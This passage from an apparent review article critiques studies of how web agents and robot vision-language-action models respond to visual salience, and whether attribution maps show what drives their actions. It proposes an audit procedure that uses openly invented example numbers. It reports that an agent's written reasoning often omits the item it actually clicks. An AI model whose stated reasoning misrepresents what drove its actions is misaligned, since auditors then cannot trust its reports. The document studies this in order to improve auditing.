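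The agents were three small open models (UI-TARS 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B) and OpenAI's computer-using agent, CUA. Each was told to find the best laptop, hotel and so on. It received screenshots of part of the page, could scroll up or down, and clicked when it had decided. Each variant had 50 trials. A separate language model judged whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the target.

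These are the click rates, followed by the mention rates, averaged over the sites:

| Target item | UI-TARS | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.1V | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% / 56% | 32% / 55% | 28% / 41% | 36% / 65% |
| Most-clicked background colour | 36% / 60% | 61% / 70% | 77% / 40% | 50% / 67% |
| Moved to the end of the list | 11% / 29% | 12% / 42% | 3% / 33% | 1% / 15% |
| Moved to the sidebar | 6% / 16% | 8% / 25% | 13% / 42% | 6% / 45% |

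The second row slightly overstates the effect of colour because it shows each agent's best result. The average rise over seven background colours was 11.7 percentage points, which is still large for a change that carries no information about the product. Enlarging the item's box to one and a half times its size raised Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32% to 68%. UI-TARS, however, clicked more often than at baseline when the box was smaller (33%).

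Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, size, position and the sharpness of the whole item matter a lot, and that fonts and text colour matter little. Their significance tests only partly support this. Most background colours, the move to the end of the list and all three levels of blur passed the usual 0.05 threshold, but none of the size variants did. The sidebar didn't pass either, although it lowered the click rate of all four agents. Three of the five text colours passed. With about 50 tests, two or three would pass by chance even if no variant had an effect.

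The experiment shows that appearance changed the agents' choices, since the text was identical. It is less clear that salience was the reason. An item at the end of a long page is outside the first screenshot, so an agent that stops scrolling early never receives it. That would explain why CUA's mention rate fell from 65% to 15%. Blurring an item makes it both less conspicuous and harder to read, and a one-pixel blur cut CUA's click rate from 36% to 6%. Shops also use coloured backgrounds to mark recommended offers, and the agents may have learned to read them that way.

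GLM-4.1V's click rate rose to 77% on green but fell to 6% on one shade of purple. The same purple raised CUA's rate to about 45%. Strong colours should all have had similar effects if salience alone explained the clicks, so the paper's statement that agents are "predominantly driven by bottom-up visual saliency" goes further than its data. The study includes no salience model. Running Itti-Koch on every variant would show whether increases in an item's salience predict increases in clicks.

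The instruction also matters, because "Find the best laptop" has no right answer. The agents may have used colour only to choose between laptops they rated about equally. It would be much more worrying if an agent asked for the cheapest laptop clicked on a more expensive one with an orange background, but the study didn't test this.

The mention rates show that an auditor cannot rely much on an agent's written reasoning. On green, GLM-4.1V clicked on the target in 77% of trials but mentioned it in 40%. Unless the judging model missed some mentions, the agent clicked on an item it had not mentioned in at least 37% of trials, even though the prompt told it to begin by listing every visible item. When the target moved to the page header, GLM-4.1V mentioned it in 92% of trials but clicked on it in 14%.

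### A map built from changes in the robot's action

The robot studies do compute attribution maps. Their subjects are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, proposed an intervention-based map for these models. It blurs random parts of the camera image $N$ times and records how far the predicted action moves from the original action $a$. The score of location $i$ is

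$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{ik})\,\|a_k - a\|^2$$

where $a_k$ is the action under mask $k$, $m_{ik}$ is 0 if that mask blurs the location and 1 if it doesn't, and $p$ is the chance that a location stays sharp. The score is therefore roughly the average squared change in the action over the masks that blurred the location. With 100 masks, a map takes about 5 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction. That is too slow for live monitoring but fast enough for an audit after the fact.

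Zhang and colleagues compared this score with two maps that take less compute, using $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA model that several recent studies use. An attention map shows how much attention each image patch receives from the others, and a token-norm map shows the length of the vector that represents each patch inside the network. In a jar-closing task, the intervention-based map highlighted the arm, the gripper's fingers and the lid, while the other two spread over background textures. In the front camera's view, 76% of the token-norm map's highest-scoring area was irrelevant to the task.

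The disagreement counts against the attention and token-norm maps, but the comparison is uneven. Both maps come from the image encoder, before the instruction enters the model, so they would be the same whatever the robot was told to do. Attention in later layers could do better. In another test, the researchers disturbed irrelevant parts of the image and checked whether the maps changed more when the action changed more. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the intervention-based score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for token norms. The intervention-based score has an advantage on this test because it is computed from actions.

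The most useful result for an auditor is that robots tended to fail more often on tasks where the attribution map highlighted more irrelevant areas. For 41 simulated tasks, the researchers calculated what share of the map's highest-scoring tenth fell on areas such as walls and distractor objects. That share had a correlation of −0.77 with the robot's success rate. Relying on the background may cause the failures, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

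But blurring favours busy areas, as it did in the Atari maps, so cluttered scenes may both make tasks harder and raise the background's score, whatever the model has learned. The mix of tasks could also contribute to the correlation, since the model succeeded in 59% of trials on training tasks and 24% on new ones. The study has neither a salience baseline nor a random one. If the same share, computed from a Laplace filter's output, also predicted failure, the correlation would reflect the scenes more than the model.

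### Hiding the object and renaming it

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) compares attention maps with two kinds of edit. The tests mainly used $\pi_{0.5}$ and an older open model, OpenVLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. On the longest tasks, about 60% of the attention from the action to the image fell on the robot and the objects it had to handle. The most-attended patch was in one of those areas 96% of the time for OpenVLA and 63% of the time for $\pi_{0.5}$.

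These figures sound reassuring. However, the main results give no corresponding figure for a salience map or a random region, and in a simulated scene the robot and the objects are where most of the edges are. The masking experiments are better evidence, because they show what happened to the task. These are the average success rates on four sets of LIBERO tasks:

| What the researchers hid | $\pi_{0.5}$ | OpenVLA |
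|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 70% |
| Target object, filled with background colour | 10% | 22% |
| Target object, filled with black | 41% | 53% |
| Target object, turned into a mosaic | 57% | 56% |
| Whole robot, filled with background colour | 30% | 0% |
| Background, filled with black | 61% | 40% |
| Background, turned into a mosaic | 79% | 67% |

Both models clearly use the target, but how much they appear to use it depends on the fill. Changing the fill changes $\pi_{0.5}$'s loss from 29 points to 76. A black patch still shows where the object is, and may even make it stand out more. Shi and colleagues see OpenVLA's dependence on the visible robot as a possible shortcut. That seems harsh, since a model needs the arm's position to steer it by camera. The hidden areas also differ in size, so it is hard to rank their importance without also hiding random regions of the same size.

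The researchers then kept the scene and edited the instruction. Replacing "book" with "mug" lowered the success rate from 90% to 30%. Replacing "butter" with "milk" lowered it only from 100% to 90%, and replacing "white mug" with "red mug" raised it from 75% to 100%. Over all seven edits, the average fell from 81% to 59%. The paper treats continued success as a sign that the robot was still carrying out the original task. The rates are all multiples of five, suggesting about 20 trials each, so the smaller differences mean little. But the average is still high enough to be a problem, because a map can highlight the right object, and hiding that object can ruin the robot's performance, even when the robot would have gone for the same object if the instruction had named a different one.

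Another experiment shows why attention maps are hard to interpret in these models. When the researchers stopped the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that produces actions from attending to the image, average success fell from 97% to 1%. Stopping it from attending to the words of the instruction lowered success by only 1.3 points. The model still uses the instruction, because words and image patches exchange information at an earlier stage, and blocking that exchange lowered success to 40%. By the time the model produces an action, an image patch may hold information from the instruction or from elsewhere in the picture, so high attention to the patch doesn't show that the pixels underneath it mattered.

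### Highlighted corners and a random control

The same difficulty may explain why several maps in *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, November 2026) highlight the corners of the image, which have no relation to the task. Their method multiplies attention weights by positive gradients and combines the results over the model's layers and over the repeated steps in which the model refines an action. They applied it to Evo-1, a small VLA model.

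Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known behavior of vision transformers, which store information about the whole image in patches that contain little information of their own. If so, the map correctly highlights a patch the network uses, but it misleads anyone who assumes the network is using what the photograph shows in that corner. They predict that masking the corner would have little effect on the robot, but they did not test this separately. They also suggest that simple scenes don't require such storage, because the corners were not highlighted in one episode from Meta-World, a benchmark with plain scenes. But their example of closing a tap, from the same benchmark, does have highlighted corners, so this part of the explanation looks doubtful.

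Salience models would normally give a blank corner a low score, so an attribution map that highlights one agrees less with the salience baseline. An auditor could mistake this lower agreement for a sign that the map is faithful.

To test their maps, the researchers hid the highest-scoring patches each time the robot planned its next movements, and let it act on what remained. In a second version, they showed the robot only the highest-scoring patches. They compared GRAF-VLA with equally many random patches and with AGVP, a method based on plain attention weights. These are success rates, with AGVP using the early layers only:

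| Patches chosen by | Meta-World, 10% hidden | Meta-World, only 30% shown | LIBERO, 10% hidden | LIBERO, only 30% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.8% | 12.6% | 84.5% | 4.8% |
| AGVP | 35.4% | 22.8% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| GRAF-VLA | 18.8% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 37.0% |

If a map is good, the robot should rarely succeed when the map's top patches are removed and often succeed when only those patches remain. Both methods easily beat choosing patches at random. GRAF-VLA does better on Meta-World and AGVP does better on LIBERO at these settings, although the researchers tuned GRAF-VLA on the same kind of test and left AGVP at its published settings.

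The random control is useful, but an edge filter might beat it too, as in the Atari tests. In a Meta-World scene, the filter would find the gripper and the one small object without access to Evo-1, and hiding those would stop the robot. The results therefore show that GRAF-VLA finds parts of the image that the robot needs, but they do not show whether finding them requires a map of the model.

In one episode, the instruction was "put the bowl on the plate", but at the start most of the visual relevance was on a bottle. The researchers suggest that the bottle may have been an obstacle in the arm's path. They also describe it as large and isolated, and salience models tend to select such objects. Removing the bottle should change the arm's path if the robot was planning to avoid it, but not if the map only reflected salience.

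### Correct turns without the landmark

Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale, also in November. They assembled 7,228 moments from simulated indoor routes in which the instruction names one visible landmark, as in "Turn slight left and move towards the black chair". They asked eight navigation models for the next action, then recorded whether it was acceptable compared with a reference route and whether the attribution map concentrated on the landmark. To test the map, they slid the landmark's outline to other places in the picture and checked whether its true position ranked in the top 5%.

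For the black chair, one model made an acceptable move and highlighted the chair. One highlighted the chair and made a wrong move, one did neither, and the other five made an acceptable move without highlighting the chair. To see whether the two things went together in general, the researchers computed

$$\mathrm{RD} = P(\text{on landmark} \mid \text{acceptable action}) - P(\text{on landmark} \mid \text{unacceptable action})$$

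The study tested 60 combinations of model, attribution method and images (current, past or both). The maps fell on the landmark in 11% to 65% of cases, depending on the combination. The difference RD ranged from −4.9 to +4.6 percentage points, and only 2 of the 60 combinations supported a positive link. For the same model, the sign of RD could change with the attribution method.

This doesn't prove that the maps were wrong. "Turn slight left" is enough to choose the next move, so a model could ignore the chair, and a faithful map would then leave it dark. Sun and colleagues therefore also filled the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the picture, then did the same to an area of identical shape elsewhere. Only 6 of 23 setups showed evidence of a larger response to filling the landmark than to filling the other area. Filling the whole picture changed the average output in all 23,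 so the models did respond to what the camera showed.

The most important result for an auditor is the correlation between attribution on the landmark and the extra response to editing it. Across samples, it ranged from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047, which means the two measures typically share about 0.2% of their variation. An auditor who sees the landmark highlighted on a map can therefore infer almost nothing about whether it affects that particular decision more than another part of the picture does.

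This result may be unreliable because the fill can leave the landmark's outline visible, and the comparison area may cover a doorway that matters just as much. The two edits also have the same shape but different visual strength, since filling with the average colour changes a red chair more than a beige wall. That difference should favour the landmark if anything, which makes 6 out of 23 look worse for the models.

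The study's only controls are the same outline and the same edit at other positions. The maps passed the localisation test 11% to 65% of the time, compared with about 5% expected for a map unrelated to the picture. But landmarks are objects, while most other positions cover bits of wall and floor, so a map of what stands out in the image, such as Itti-Koch, might pass just as often. The study doesn't show whether the attribution maps did better than that.

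### One decision, worked through

An auditor could combine these designs to test the robot with the bowl and the bottle. The procedure below uses the restyled target from the web study, the edited instruction and hidden objects from VLA-Trace, the matched control area from the navigation audit, and the fixed random noise from GRAF-VLA. None of the five papers runs the whole procedure, and all the numbers are made up.

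1. Compute the attribution map for the decision, and run Itti-Koch, the intensity-contrast model and an edge filter on the same image. Add up each map's scores within each object.
2. Keep the image and change the instruction to "pick up the bottle". The model-blind maps stay the same by construction.
3. Swap the colours, so that the bowl is dull and the bottle bright, and repeat both instructions.
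4. Write down the order in which the attribution map predicts that removing things will change the action. Then remove them one at a time and measure the change.

Steps 1 to 3 give four situations. Suppose that the arm always goes to one of the two objects, and that the last two columns show how each map divides its score between them:

| Instruction | Bright object | Arm goes to the bowl | Attribution on the bowl | Itti-Koch score on the bowl |
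|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Bowl | 98% | 80% | 85% |
| Bowl | Bottle | 80% | 45% | 15% |
| Bottle | Bowl | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| Bottle | Bottle | 4% | 35% | 15% |

The first row is the original scene, where everything looked fine. The instruction's effect on the arm is the average difference between rows that differ only in the instruction: (98 − 30 + 80 − 4)/2 = 72 points. The effect of colour, calculated the same way, is (98 − 80 + 30 − 4)/2 = 22 points. For the attribution map, the same calculations give 10 points for the instruction and 35 for colour. For Itti-Koch, they give 0 for the instruction and 70 for colour.

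So this robot mostly does as it is told, but colour sways it more than it should. The map has the opposite balance and makes the robot look far more dependent on colour than it is. Both problems are present at once, and the original scene revealed neither. Clearer patterns would allow clearer conclusions:

| Arm follows | Map follows | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | The instruction controls the choice in these scenes, and the map is more than a copy of the image. It could still be unfaithful. |
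| Instruction | Colour | The map is no evidence about this robot. The test found no fault in the robot itself. |
| Colour | Colour | The robot follows salience. The map may be faithful or may copy the image, and only removal can help to separate the two. |
| Colour | Instruction | The robot follows salience and the map hides it. |
| Neither (always the bowl) | Neither (always the bowl) | The robot has a habit that ignores the instruction. The map may have identified the object correctly. |

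If the arm fails in the recoloured scene, one more check is needed, because a dull bowl may be hard to see. If the arm finds a grey bowl next to a grey bottle but not next to an orange bottle, the bright distractor caused the failure. The new colours should also have appeared in the robot's training data, so that unfamiliarity can't explain a failure.

Step 4 tests whether the map is faithful. Take the second situation, with a dull bowl, a bright bottle and the instruction to pick up the bowl. Besides the two objects, the auditor removes a plate, a reflection on the table and, as a control, a bare patch of table:

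| Removed | Attribution | Itti-Koch | Actual change in the arm's first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 27% | 9% | 6.0 cm |
| Bottle | 33% | 51% | 2.0 cm |
| Plate | 20% | 10% | 1.5 cm |
| Reflection | 15% | 25% | 0.3 cm |
| Bare table | 5% | 5% | 0.1 cm |

The Spearman correlation with the actual changes is 0.90 for the attribution map and 0.30 for Itti-Koch, so the map seems to contain information about the robot that the image alone doesn't supply. But it ranks the wrong object first, and the top object is what most people read off a heatmap. One scene is also weak evidence. Five of the 120 possible orders of five items would score 0.90 or better, so a random order would do as well about once in 24 tries. The auditor needs to repeat the test on many scenes.

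If the attribution map keeps outperforming every model-blind map, the auditor may use it to predict what matters to this robot in similar scenes. If it does no better than Itti-Koch, a filter with no access to the robot, it adds nothing to what that filter provides. If it gives a high score to something whose removal changes nothing, such as a blank corner, the auditor shouldn't report it as a reason for the action.

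How the auditor removes an object also matters, given how much the choice of fill changed the results in VLA-Trace. In a simulator, the best method is to redraw the scene without the object. But removing the bowl also makes the instruction impossible to follow, so any competent robot would change its movement. Moving the bowl 10 centimetres is a gentler test because the robot can still follow the instruction, and an arm that uses the bowl's position should shift its path to match.

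An auditor testing a web agent should give it an instruction with a right answer, such as finding the cheapest laptop. The auditor gives that laptop a plain background and a more expensive one an orange background, swaps the backgrounds, and repeats both versions with an instruction to find the laptop with the most memory. Attribution methods that need gradients or attention weights won't work on an agent like CUA, which is available only through a commercial interface. The auditor can still restyle the page, change the instruction and count the clicks, which is enough to find out whether the agent clicks what stands out.
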